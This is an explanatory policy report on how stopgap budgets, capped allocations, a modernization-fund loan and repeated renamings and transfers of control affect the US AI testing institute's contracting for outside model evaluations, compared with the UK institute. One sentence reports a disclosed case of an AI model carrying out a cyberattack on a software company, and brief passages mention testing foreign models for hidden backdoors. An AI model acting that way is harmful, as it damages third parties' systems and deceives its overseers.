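GAO's *Continuing Resolutions* (2009) gives the clearest account of how stopgap funding creates extra work. It examined six agencies, including the Food and Drug Administration and the Federal Bureau of Investigation. Officials described delays in hiring and contracting, and often had to issue several short contracts or grants instead of one. The Bureau of Prisons estimated that awarding one prison's construction contract late added about $5.4 million to the cost.

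These case studies rely largely on what officials reported, so they cannot show how often CRs delay contracts across the government. The prison figure has little relevance to AI testing contracts, which don't involve locking in construction prices. The repeated paperwork is more relevant, because a small contract may need nearly as many approvals as a large one, and a small testing office has fewer people to obtain them.

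*Operating Under a Continuing Resolution* (Young and Gilmore, RAND, 2019) found no general link between continuing resolutions and late contract awards or higher costs in defence procurement. This is evidence against the idea that every continuing resolution causes serious harm, although Young and Gilmore described their work as a limited assessment.

RAND may have found so little partly because officials plan around CRs. GAO's *Defense Budget* (2021) reports that the Pentagon had adapted to years of late budgets by, for example, scheduling some activities for later in the year. If an official expects a CR and plans an award for April, an award signed in April counts as on time, even if the agency could have used the work in October. The Pentagon also has a large contracting workforce and buys many of the same items every year. The US institute has much less room to move money and staff,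 and developers' release dates may not fit its budget calendar. The RAND result is therefore only weak evidence that CRs do little harm to a small testing office.

Liebman and Mahoney (2017) studied spending at the end of the fiscal year in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* Using federal contract records, they found that agencies spent 4.9 times as much in the last week of the year as in an average week. Among 686 major information technology projects, worth about $130 billion in total, those from the last week had roughly two to six times the odds of a lower quality rating.

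The obvious explanation is that officials buy worse projects when their unspent funds are about to expire. The Department of Justice has special authority to carry over unused funds for information technology, and its year-end surge in such spending was much smaller than that of other agencies.

Like the Justice Department, the US institute has research money that mostly does not expire, so the year-end quality problem should affect its contracts less than a typical agency's. A late budget could still force it to make hurried choices. If a developer plans to release a model in June and the budget arrives in late March, the institute has about ten weeks to buy and complete a test.

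## How uncertain the US institute's budget has been

The US institute received $10 million in each of fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. This small budget is less steady than it might look to a contractor, because the 2026 figure was a maximum and some of the institute's money came from a loan that may not recur. The White House has asked for $27 million for 2027, but Congress has not yet passed a budget for that year.

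### The budget from 2024 to 2027

Several of the proposals below give a figure only for NIST's main research account, which funds the institute, or for a larger total.

| Fiscal year | Stage | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Enacted | $857.2 million for the research account, plus $222.8 million for projects chosen by members of Congress; $10 million for AISI |
| 2025 | Enacted (full-year CR) | $857.2 million for the research account, including $51 million for AI; $10 million for the institute |
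| 2025 and 2026 | Technology Modernization Fund | $10 million loan to the institute, spread over both years |
| 2026 | President's request | A cut of $325 million to NIST as a whole |
| 2026 | House subcommittee | $1.28 billion for NIST as a whole, a rise of nearly $123 million |
| 2026 | Enacted | $1,249.2 million for the research account, including at least $55 million for AI and up to $10 million for CAISI |
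| 2027 | President's request | $729.2 million for the research account, including $73 million for AI, of which $27 million is for CAISI |
| 2027 | House committee | $1,000 million for the research account |
| 2027 | Senate committee draft | $81.06 billion for all the agencies in the Commerce bill |
| 2027 | In force until 11 December | CR at the 2026 rate |

The research account totals for 2024 and 2025 come from NIST, and MeriTalk reported the 2026 request and the House subcommittee's response. An official planning CAISI's 2026 contracts had to allow for either a deep cut to NIST's budget or an increase.

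The range for 2027 is wider still. The President's request would cut NIST's budget by more than half, from $1,847.1 million to $853.9 million, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). But $663.2 million of that drop comes from one-off projects that members of Congress had added, so the total overstates the cut to NIST's own science. Excluding those projects, the research account would fall by about 14%, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million.

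AI is the only research programme that would grow under NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. CAISI would get an extra $16 million, with $11 million for rapid testing of new models and $5 million for research and published evaluations. NIST expects to publish eight rapid testing reports in 2027 with the increase and four without it. The same request would cut quantum research by 32% and biotechnology by 35%, relative to what those programmes would need to keep up with inflation. Congress rejected the President's proposed cuts for 2026, and if it does so again, it will have less money for CAISI's increase.

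Neither chamber has settled the institute's budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) is a draft dated 12 November, and the summary at the front of its accompanying statement supports AI research at NIST but gives no amount for the institute. As of mid-November, the committee's chair, Susan Collins, had not announced whether or when the committee would meet to debate its bills, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). Two months into the fiscal year, the institute therefore does not know whether to plan for $10 million or $27 million.

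### What "up to $10 million" means

Congress set the 2026 amounts for AI in an explanatory statement, the document accompanying an appropriations act in which Congress tells agencies how to divide the money. According to the wording quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, NIST must spend "no less than $55,000,000" on AI research and measurement, of which "up to $10,000,000" is for expanding its AI work through CAISI.

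The first amount is a minimum and the second is a maximum. Neither is a separate appropriation, because Congress appropriated a single sum to the research account. An explanatory statement does not usually legally bind an agency as an act does, but agencies tend to follow it closely because the same committees write their next budget.

In a tight year, NIST could give CAISI $6 million, spend the other $4 million on AI researchers in its laboratories, and still meet the $55 million minimum. CAISI would approve fewer purchases, and NIST would not have to break a contract or ask Congress for a new law. A manager who wanted to avoid layoffs elsewhere in NIST would have a good reason to do this, since it is easier to drop an unsigned contract than a permanent employee. The current CR carries over the terms of the 2026 act, so NIST probably has the same freedom this autumn.

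Giving CAISI more than $10 million is harder. It would not by itself exceed the appropriation, but it could count as reprogramming, which means moving money within an appropriation to a use different from the one Congress was told about. According to Federal Budget IQ, agencies covered by the 2026 act need the committees' approval to cut or reprogram any programme listed in the statement, and must submit reprogramming requests by July. The committees might argue that giving CAISI $6 million is a cut and so also needs their approval, but NIST could reply that "up to" allows any smaller amount.

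People who want a larger budget for the institute sometimes leave out that its $10 million is a maximum. In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to House appropriators that Congress had "allocated" $10 million to CAISI. An evaluator who relied on that letter would think the money was more secure than it is. NIST's request for 2027 lists CAISI's existing base as $11 million, which is above the maximum, and does not explain the difference. CAISI may be using some of NIST's general AI money, or NIST may have added an allowance for inflation and rounded up.

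### The Technology Modernization Fund loan

The institute's other large source of money is the Technology Modernization Fund, which lends to federal agencies so they can improve their computer systems and digital services. The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages buildings and purchasing for the government, runs the fund, and a board led by the federal chief information officer chooses the projects. NIST therefore has to satisfy officials outside the Commerce Department to get this money, and it cannot give CAISI more of it when an evaluation becomes urgent.

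The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours a larger budget for CAISI, describes the money as a $10 million loan spread over fiscal years 2025 and 2026, but does not give the loan's terms. Under the fund's general rules, agencies sign an agreement to repay, normally within five years, although since 2021 the board has let some repay only part of what they receive. Repaying the full loan over five years would cost NIST $2 million a year, a fifth of CAISI's annual allocation. If the board asked for little or nothing back, the loan would work much like a grant.

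The loan also has a narrower purpose than the institute's appropriation. It covers evaluating AI models for dual-use capabilities (those with both civilian and harmful uses) and helping agencies adopt AI securely. Testing whether a model helps with biological weapons would fit that purpose, but a contract to support American negotiators on international standards would be harder to justify.

It is also unclear how quickly NIST received the money. Its budget submission records a $4.3 million transfer from GSA in 2025 for "IT modernization" and none in 2026. NIST does not name the fund, but the transfer may be the first instalment of the loan. If so, the 2026 budget figures leave out the remaining $5.7 million.

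A second loan would depend on Congress keeping the fund open. Under the law that created the fund, its authority to support new projects expires unless Congress renews it. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the latest renewal was in the September 2026 CR. If that authority ended, NIST would probably keep a loan it had already agreed, but it could not count on another.

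The loan also explains why published figures for the institute's budget differ. The Institute for Progress puts the 2026 budget at about $15 million by adding half of the loan to the $10 million appropriation, while FedScoop reports $10 million because it counts only appropriations. Both figures are correct, but only the appropriation is likely to recur. One-off money can suit an outside contract better than a permanent post, because a permanent post needs a salary every year.

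### What the institute's tasks would cost

The Institute for Progress estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it. The estimate covers the tasks in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and in Commerce Secretary Lutnick's announcement of CAISI. The researchers grouped these tasks into four areas and estimated the staff each area would need, using interviews with evaluation organizations and staffing levels at bodies such as UK AISI.

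| Area of work | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI progress and running evaluations | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings, international standards and work with industry | $10.2 million |
| Remainder, including support staff, computing and contracts | About $32 million |

A "limited" CAISI would cost $26 million a year, close to the White House's request for 2027. It could run basic evaluations of new American and foreign models and write basic standards, but it would drop many secondary tasks and do little work with industry or foreign governments.

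Both estimates depend heavily on the cost of staff. The Institute for Progress assumes a salary of $195,200 and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits and NIST's running costs, which gives about $350,000 per person. It then adds 10% for other overheads. Contracts and grants add another 10% of the total for staff and overheads, and computing adds 8%. At these rates, the limited version would have about $2.2 million a year for contracts and grants, and the full version about $7.1 million.

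For readers interested in outside evaluation work, the $2.2 million contracting figure is the weakest part of the Institute for Progress's estimate. It comes from a fixed percentage, and nobody has priced the individual studies the US institute might buy. A single large uplift trial could use much of the money. The Institute for Progress also assumes that many tests can run for years before they need major updates, whereas UK AISI expects to keep renewing its own. The estimate uses the same salary for all staff, which the Institute for Progress acknowledges is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers.

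NIST's plan would put about $3 million of the extra $16 million into research and development contracts, $2.1 million into other services from outside the government and $0.8 million into grants, which together make up 37% of the increase. Some of the services, such as software support, may have nothing to do with model testing, but NIST clearly expects to buy a larger share of the work than the Institute for Progress does.

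The Institute for Progress suggests several ways to raise money without waiting for Congress. NIST could move funds from its other laboratories, but it might need the committees' approval because of the $10 million maximum. The Commerce Department has a fund for one-time expenses, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year, that could pay for a single large purchase. Other agencies could pay CAISI for evaluations or lend it staff. The Institute for Progress considers these last options too small and piecemeal to support even a limited CAISI.

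### What $10 million leaves for outside work

A rough calculation shows how quickly salaries use up a $10 million budget. It rests on these assumptions:

- NIST gives the institute the full $10 million, with no other income and no loan to repay.
- Each employee costs $350,000 a year, and other overheads add 10%, as in the Institute for Progress's estimate.
- Computing costs 8% of the total for staff and overheads.
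- Everything left over goes to outside contracts and grants.

| Employees | Staff and overheads | Computing | Left for outside work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | $5.78 million | $0.46 million | $3.76 million |
| 20 | $7.70 million | $0.62 million | $1.68 million |
| 22 | $8.47 million | $0.68 million | $0.85 million |
| 24 | $9.24 million | $0.74 million | $0.02 million |

With 22 employees, the institute could buy about four contracts the size of the $200,000 virology test described earlier. Each additional employee would cost about $416,000 with overheads and computing, or roughly as much as two of those contracts. The institute could afford the $3 million testing contract from the CR example only if it had 16 or fewer employees. If it also had to repay $2 million a year to the Technology Modernization Fund, it could not afford both 20 employees and any outside work.

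The result depends heavily on the cost of staff. NIST's request for 2027 implies pay and benefits of only about $203,000 per full-time employee, excluding buildings and administration. At that rate, employing 22 people would leave about $4.7 million for outside work. The true cost probably lies between the two estimates, because the institute uses NIST's offices and finance staff but may not pay for all of them from its own $10 million.

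Managers also have some choice over which costs to cut. They could buy less computing if developers provided free access to their models, or leave a post empty and use the salary for a contract. But employees have to write each contract's specification and check the results, so a smaller staff may not be able to use a larger contracting budget.

### Proposals to authorize more

At a House hearing on 22 July 2026, Representative Obernolte asked Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, whether CAISI had enough resources. Kratsios replied that it "can certainly benefit from more resources". He said that the government struggles to recruit people who could earn far more at companies, and that he wanted experts to join for "tours of duty". Obernolte thought CAISI would eventually need close to $100 million a year. He pointed to OpenAI's disclosure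 that week that one of its models had carried out a cyberattack on the software company Hugging Face. Kratsios did not name an amount in FedScoop's account.

Obernolte's own bill, H.R. 9363, would authorize much less. The June text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) sets $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. Roll Call reported that when the House Science Committee debated the bill that month, Obernolte called this amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount. The committee's chair, Brian Babin, also supported more than $20 million but wanted to avoid a figure that might hold up the bill. The committee approved the bill unanimously in June, and it had gone no further when FedScoop covered it in July.

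Obernolte and Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* would authorize $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029. It would also give CAISI new duties, including licensing private organizations to audit AI developers and receiving reports of serious safety incidents. The 2 June text is a discussion draft, which sponsors circulate for comment before introducing a bill. Roll Call still described it as a draft at the end of June.

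Congress would still have to appropriate the money under either authorization, and it could choose a different amount. The $20 million in H.R. 9363 is below the $27 million that the White House requested for 2027. Both authorizations would expire, H.R. 9363 after five years and the draft after three, so evaluators could plan further ahead but couldn't count on the institute as a permanent customer.

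The draft gives CAISI one way to raise money without an appropriation, which is to charge fees to large AI developers and to the auditors it licenses. It could spend the proceeds "without further appropriation and without fiscal year limitation", so fee income could keep a contract going when Congress was late with the budget. CAISI would first have to set the fees through a formal rule-making, which would take time, and it could not charge more than its costs. It would also depend partly on money from the companies whose models it tests.

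### The case for a smaller budget

There is a reasonable case for keeping CAISI small, or at least letting it grow slowly, because other organizations can do some of the work. The Institute for Progress itself expects CAISI to develop chemical, biological and nuclear tests with agencies that already have the expertise, and notes that industry is good at measuring general capabilities.

NIST may also have trouble spending a large increase quickly. It had $51 million for AI in 2025 but committed only $38.2 million, and it employed the equivalent of 67 full-time staff against 81 approved positions. It then planned to commit $70 million in 2026, about $14 million more than that year's appropriation, using money left from earlier years. These figures cover all of NIST's AI work, and NIST does not break out CAISI's share. The late 2025 budget also left NIST less time to hire people and sign contracts,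 so the figures don't show that the money was unnecessary.

A narrower role would suit a small budget better. The institute could publish test methods and check other people's results, while private evaluators and agencies with their own laboratories tested the models. The institute would then have fewer urgent purchases to make around release dates, so a late budget would disrupt less of its work. Someone would still have to pay for the tests, though, and most other agencies work under the same CRs. If companies paid instead, the government would have less control over which risks the evaluators examined and whether it saw the full results.

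## What changed when the US institute was reorganized

Between June 2025 and October 2026, the US institute got two new names, a new mission, at least three heads and, reportedly, two supervisors in the White House. These changes affect contracts differently, though people call them all reorganization. A new name changes only what people call the office. A new mission changes what it aims to test, new leadership changes who picks the projects, and a transfer of control gives another organization a say over those projects. Two of these changes can happen on the same day, so it is easy to blame the wrong one for a late contract.

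### From AISI to CAISSI

Officials could change the institute so often because no law fixed its name, duties or place in the government. Early in 2025, Senator Todd Young held back a bill to authorize AISI until he knew what the new administration wanted, and he was willing to change the institute's name. Senator Ted Cruz had blocked an earlier version. In February, AISI's staff feared for their jobs because layoffs had begun elsewhere in the Commerce Department. Sources told Axios that the layoffs might spare technical staff, which would have protected AISI's employees. They also said that no company had withdrawn from its voluntary testing commitments.

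On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned AISI into CAISI and gave it a new list of duties. It stayed inside NIST.

CAISI's leadership began to change in April 2026, when the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Some officials attributed his removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic, the Wall Street Journal reported in an article that also ran in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Chris Fall replaced him. At about the same time, Lutnick invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the institute. An unnamed senior Commerce official described the invitation to the news site The Information, whose report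 CNA summarized in October.

In May, CAISI took down a notice about its testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, on instructions from the White House. In June, Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity (Federal Register, 2026). The order set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine advanced models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). While the government was putting the order into effect, officials including Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. CAISI continued to test models and work with other agencies.

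Fall left in July, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*.

On 29 September, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which told agencies to replace "AI" with "SI", and by 12 October CAISI had become CAISSI. That day The Information reported a plan to move three unnamed senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. In November, Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, replaced Cairncross, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. It is unclear whether she also took over his role at CAISSI.

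The effect of each kind of change depends on how far a purchase has got:

| Change | Signed contract | Open solicitation | Planned purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| New name | Continues; the paperwork may need updating | Continues; the wording may need an amendment | Little or no effect |
| New mission | Continues unless NIST ends it | NIST may rewrite or cancel it | NIST may drop it at no cost |
| New leadership | Continues if someone can supervise and accept the work | Continues if reviewers remain | May wait for the new head |
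| Transfer of control | Continues while NIST remains the buyer | May need more people's agreement | May wait for the White House |

### Why a renamed office is the same buyer

The United States is the buyer in contracts for the institute's work, acting through a contracting officer at NIST. The institute is an office within an agency, so it is not a party to them. If the virologists from the earlier example had signed a contract in August 2026 to write a test for CAISI, the United States would still have owed them the same money in October, when the office was called CAISSI.

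When the government renames an office, the contracting officer can update the name or the billing address in a contract through an administrative modification, which does not affect either side's rights or require the contractor's signature. A contractor that changes its own legal name, however, normally has to sign an agreement with the government before its contracts can carry the new name.

Small mistakes are still possible, such as a payment clerk returning an invoice addressed to an office that no longer appears in the system. The autumn 2026 renaming came while NIST was moving to its new payment system, so contractors had two reasons to check where to send their invoices.

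### The notice rule

Section 505 of the act that funds the Commerce Department can require an agency to notify Congress before renaming an office, but only if the agency reprograms money to do it. GAO's *Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General* (2020) quotes the 2018 wording, which bars a reprogramming that "reorganizes or renames offices, programs or activities" unless the agency notifies both appropriations committees 15 days ahead. A similar clause for fiscal year 2006, which NIST keeps online, also covered relocating an office or its employees. Congress kept section 505 in the 2026 act and applied its procedures to transfers of money within NASA, among other things.

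GAO reads the notification rule narrowly. In April 2018, the Commerce Department's inspector general created a chief of staff position and rearranged the office's audit, evaluation and administrative work. The office then asked GAO whether it should have notified Congress. GAO looked for a breakdown of how Congress had expected the office to divide its money. It found none in the explanatory statement, the committee reports or the department's operating plan, so it used the office's own budget request, which listed three programmes and types of cost such as travel and equipment. Because the inspector general had not moved money between any of these categories, GAO concluded that the office had not reprogrammed anything and did not have to notify Congress.

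By the same test, Commerce could probably rename the institute twice without notice if it kept spending the money under the same budget headings. The new mission of June 2025 is harder to judge, because NIST might have taken money from another AI programme to pay for the new duties. Moving three officials to the White House could also require notice if NIST shifted money to do it and the current clause still covers relocated employees.

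It is not publicly known whether Commerce notified the committees about any of these changes. The lack of a public notice is weak evidence of a violation, because section 505 requires the agency to notify the committees, not the public, and no notice was due if no money moved. Congress can set a stricter rule, as it did in the 2026 act when it barred the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission from starting any reorganization until the commission had notified the committees.

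The rule has little direct effect on an outside evaluator. It might delay a reorganization by 15 days, but it would block a testing contract only if NIST planned to pay for the contract with the money it had to report.

### Executive Order 14434

The order of 29 September is a good test of whether a new name does harm by itself, because it changed very little except the government's vocabulary. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the full text. Agencies must use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and other documents that are not statutes. For now, the new term covers exactly the technologies that federal law defines as artificial intelligence.

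Under section 2(b), agencies do not have to rewrite contracts, grants, regulations or other "historical documents" from before the order. A contract signed in August to evaluate "AI systems" therefore stays as it is.

The administration says it changed the term because the old one undersells the technology. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that Trump told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" makes it "sound fake". Hindustan Times describes the change as an attempt to improve the public's view of AI, and cites a poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails.

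NIST began using the term almost immediately. It last edited its main AI topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), on 30 September 2026, the day after Trump signed the order.

The order is less clear about solicitations that were open when it was signed, because Section 2(b) mentions contracts and grants but not solicitations. One contracting officer might treat an open solicitation as a historical document and leave it alone, while another might amend it to use the new term. An amendment that only changes the words should take little time, although bidders would have to check that nothing else had changed. *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, a law firm analysis on Mondaq, predicts that "SI" will appear in future solicitations and advises contractors to ask whether the requirements remain the same.

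A small evaluator might also miss an invitation because the terminology has changed. National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* points out that a federal document that never mentions "artificial intelligence" may use "super intelligence" instead. A non-profit that searches the government's contracting website for "AI evaluation" would not find a notice about "SI evaluation". Large contractors with staff who follow federal purchasing every day are less likely to miss it.

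A new statutory definition could cause more trouble than the name. The order gave Kratsios until 28 November to send the President draft legislation that defines "super intelligence". Contract requirements and grant programmes often use the current definition of AI, so a narrower or broader one could change which systems future contracts cover. Only Congress can change the statutory definition, and the order does not specify whether the draft will be public, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). The firm expects the order to change very little for most companies in the near term.

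### The Pentagon's renamed office

In November 2026, the Department of Defense renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. According to ExecutiveGov, the department expected existing programmes, open solicitations and partnerships with companies to continue during the change. Its officials therefore seem to regard the office as the same organization with a new name, which matters under the CR's stricter defence clause.

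The department itself made this promise when it announced the change, and it is too early to know whether contracts will be signed on time. But the office has already become harder for outsiders to deal with. Its redesigned website names only two officials, fewer than earlier versions did. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that spokespersons would not confirm who was running the Maven Smart System, the department's main AI platform for command and intelligence. An anonymous source told Vincent that the programme's director had left the post and that several other senior roles were unfilled.

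When an agency changes its name, website and staff together, a company may not know whom to ask about a contract, even though the new name itself does not create vacancies. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official who now runs an AI start-up, told Vincent that reorganizing is normal but that hiding who is in charge makes a transition harder.

The Pentagon office can probably handle such problems more easily than the US institute. In July it gave Accenture Federal Services an $821 million task order, about 82 times the institute's yearly allocation. An office that makes awards of that size is likely to have several people who can keep a purchase moving when one leaves.

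### When the mission changes

The new mission Lutnick gave CAISI could affect purchases much more than the institute's new name. Under President Biden, AISI had been the main government contact for testing the "safety, security, and trustworthiness" of advanced models. Lutnick told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". He also asked it to assess foreign AI systems and guard against foreign regulation of American technology. He argued that earlier policy had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. Cruz's spokesperson similarly described AISI as built on an "alarmist notion that AI is 'unsafe'".

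Much of the earlier work fits the new mission. Testing whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon fits both the old mission and the new one. A study of whether a model treats ethnic groups unfairly is easier to justify as a test of trustworthiness than as a test of a demonstrable security risk, though the words "such as" in the new mission statement leave some room for it. A search for hidden backdoors in a foreign model became easier to justify under the new mission.

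If NIST had signed a contract for the fairness study in May 2025, it would still have been bound by it in June. NIST could have let the evaluator finish, declined an option for a second year, or ended the contract early and paid the costs of stopping. It could not simply have told the evaluator to look for backdoors instead. The government can order changes within a contract's general scope, but a different kind of work normally needs a new contract.

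If the fairness study had still been open for bids, NIST could have rewritten the invitation. But under long-standing purchasing rules, a contracting officer has to cancel a competition and start again if a late change is so large that other organizations would probably have bid had they known about it. In the four-month purchase described earlier, a new mission in the third month could waste almost all of the work done by then. If the study had only been on a manager's list, NIST could have dropped it without telling anyone outside the agency.

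New duties may also count as new starts, which NIST cannot pay for with CR money.

The June 2026 halt to public reports restricted what the institute could do with its results but left its list of duties unchanged. An evaluator already under contract could still deliver a test and get paid, because payment depends on an official accepting the work, not on NIST publishing it. The evaluator's own right to publish would depend on the contract. The institute still publishes some of its work, including the draft guidance on uplift studies released in November, but that guidance covers methods, while the halt applied to findings about particular models.

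### When the people change

When the White House removed Burns as the institute's director, NIST's contracts stayed in force and its contracting officers could keep running open competitions, because their authority to sign contracts comes through the Commerce Department.

Losing a junior official may disrupt work already under way more than losing the director. A contracting officer usually appoints a technical specialist to answer the contractor's questions, monitor progress and check the results. If that specialist leaves, the contracting officer has to appoint a replacement, who needs time to understand the project. The layoffs that AISI's staff feared in February 2025 could therefore have disrupted running contracts more than the later changes of director. However, the institute seems to have kept much of its expertise. In July 2026, Transformer reported that people still widely regarded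 the institute's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington.

Directors have more influence over purchases that have not started. Fall stayed for three months, while the example competition takes four months from invitation to signature. Even if he had approved the competition in his first week, he would have left before anyone signed the contract, and Raman would have had to decide whether to continue it.

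As acting head, Raman might approve a $200,000 expert review with little thought but be more reluctant to commit the institute to a three-year research programme that a permanent director might not want. That possibility gives staff a reason to propose small projects and postpone large ones until they have a permanent director, though it does not show that he has held up a purchase.

### When the White House takes control

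The events of May and June 2026 show that White House officials could decide what CAISI told the public. There is no similar public evidence that they have approved or blocked its purchases.

Kratsios and Davies cannot legally sign a contract for NIST. The money is in NIST's account, and NIST's certifying and contracting officers have to approve its use. Moving three CAISSI officials to the White House would not change this. If one of them had been approving purchases, NIST would probably have to give that task to somebody who stayed. Signed contracts would continue in the meantime, but new requests could be delayed until the handover.

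The institute's staff may want informal agreement from several people before they commit money. For a cyber test of a new model, these could include Raman, Kratsios and perhaps Davies. They might also include Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created on 4 October to coordinate federal work on AI. According to Crowell & Moring, the group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so the report is due by about 1 February 2027. A cautious manager might delay a large purchase until the report comes out, even though no rule requires it.

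The administration says it made the October plan because coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISSI's leaders closer to White House decisions on AI. This is plausible, since Transformer reports that CAISI had only a small part in the decisions to put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and to delay OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The institute seems to have tested an Anthropic model a few days before the model went offline, but the results apparently had little influence. With its leaders in the White House, the institute might find it easier to get its results used and its purchases approved. The White House has also asked Congress for $27 million for the institute in 2027, so it does not appear to be trying to underfund the institute.

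Critics blame the White House for much of the confusion. Some of the administration's own officials complained that the June order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to the Journal's report in Hindustan Times. Analysts also doubted that security agencies would share test results with outside researchers as CAISI had. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, wanted the institute to have more resources and responsibilities. David Sacks, a White House adviser, worried that an overzealous testing process under any agency would slow the release of new models.

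Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Intelligence Committee, accused the administration of having to "redo something it hastily dismantled in its first year", according to Eastern Mirror's *Donald Trump signs AI order to boost cyber defence*. He was comparing the June order with Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump had revoked. The charge applies less to the institute, because it kept testing models throughout.

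The draft bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would move the institute out of NIST to another part of the Commerce Department. H.R. 9363 would only require a study of such a move. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Departments of Energy, Defense or State. Transformer does not expect the institute to leave NIST soon.

NIST could not transfer the institute's money on its own, because agencies may move funds between appropriations only where a law permits it, as GAO notes. The bill would also have to cover existing contracts. When Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in 2002, the law kept the contracts of the transferred agencies in force. A similar provision would protect evaluators with signed contracts. Bidders for new work would probably have to wait until the institute's new parent agency had the money and a contracting officer to award the work.

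## What changed when the UK institute was renamed

UK AISI changed its name in February 2025, four months before the US institute's first name change. Politicians in both countries wanted to emphasize security, but the British institute did not also face a shutdown or a stopgap budget. If a new name is enough to disrupt outside evaluation work, there should be signs of disruption in the UK too.

### What Peter Kyle announced

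Peter Kyle, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February. Ten days later he explained it in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons committee that scrutinizes the department. Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He also thought it matched public expectations of such a body.

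The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which would do research with the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. One of the team's subjects was the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, including open models that anyone can download.

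His letter named several security partners, including the National Cyber Security Centre, the Laboratory for AI Security Research and the Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The last of these was already helping the institute assess models' dual-use scientific abilities.

Kyle set aside bias and freedom of speech, which he said other parts of his department covered through a competition for fairness research and its work on AI assurance. But he kept the risk that AI models might themselves become dangerous even if nobody misused them, which has little to do with crime or hostile states. He cited the *International AI Safety Report* on this point.

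### Was it a real change?

The government argued that the new name better described what the institute was already doing. Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) also said the new name better reflected the team's existing priorities. That was a slight exaggeration, since he had just given the institute a new team and new instructions on which models to test.

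LBC's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* (2025) reports that some technology experts feared a move away from safety towards national security. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, was more worried about military use. Khlaaf (2025) welcomed the prospect of UK AISI examining the dangers of using advanced models in defence, including the risk that an adversary could extract sensitive training data. But she warned that superficial tests could make such systems look ready before they were, and she wanted evaluators kept separate from industry partnerships.

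The government announced the new name and an agreement with Anthropic, whose models UK AISI tests, on the same day. A different government unit made the agreement, which covered the use of AI in public services and science. But UK AISI's work also depends on companies' cooperation, and Kyle told Parliament that it was "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with them. Khlaaf's objection is about the independence and quality of the tests, so it would apply even if the institute bought as much outside work as before.

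### How British budgets differ

HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) sets departments' day-to-day budgets until 2028-29 and their capital budgets until 2029-30. British public accounts treat most research as capital, so a research body can often plan its spending further ahead than an ordinary government office.

Departments submit annual spending requests, called Estimates, to Parliament, and MPs usually vote on them in July, more than three months into the financial year. An advance called a Vote on Account covers the gap and is usually worth 45% of the previous year's amount. Like a US continuing resolution, the advance is meant for existing services. A department may need a separate advance from the Treasury's Contingencies Fund to start a new service before July.

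The UK has no equivalent of a US government shutdown, for political as well as legal reasons. The government normally has a majority in the House of Commons, and a government that could not pass its spending plans would have to resign or call an election. A US president can request $27 million for CAISI and stay in office even if Congress provides only $10 million.

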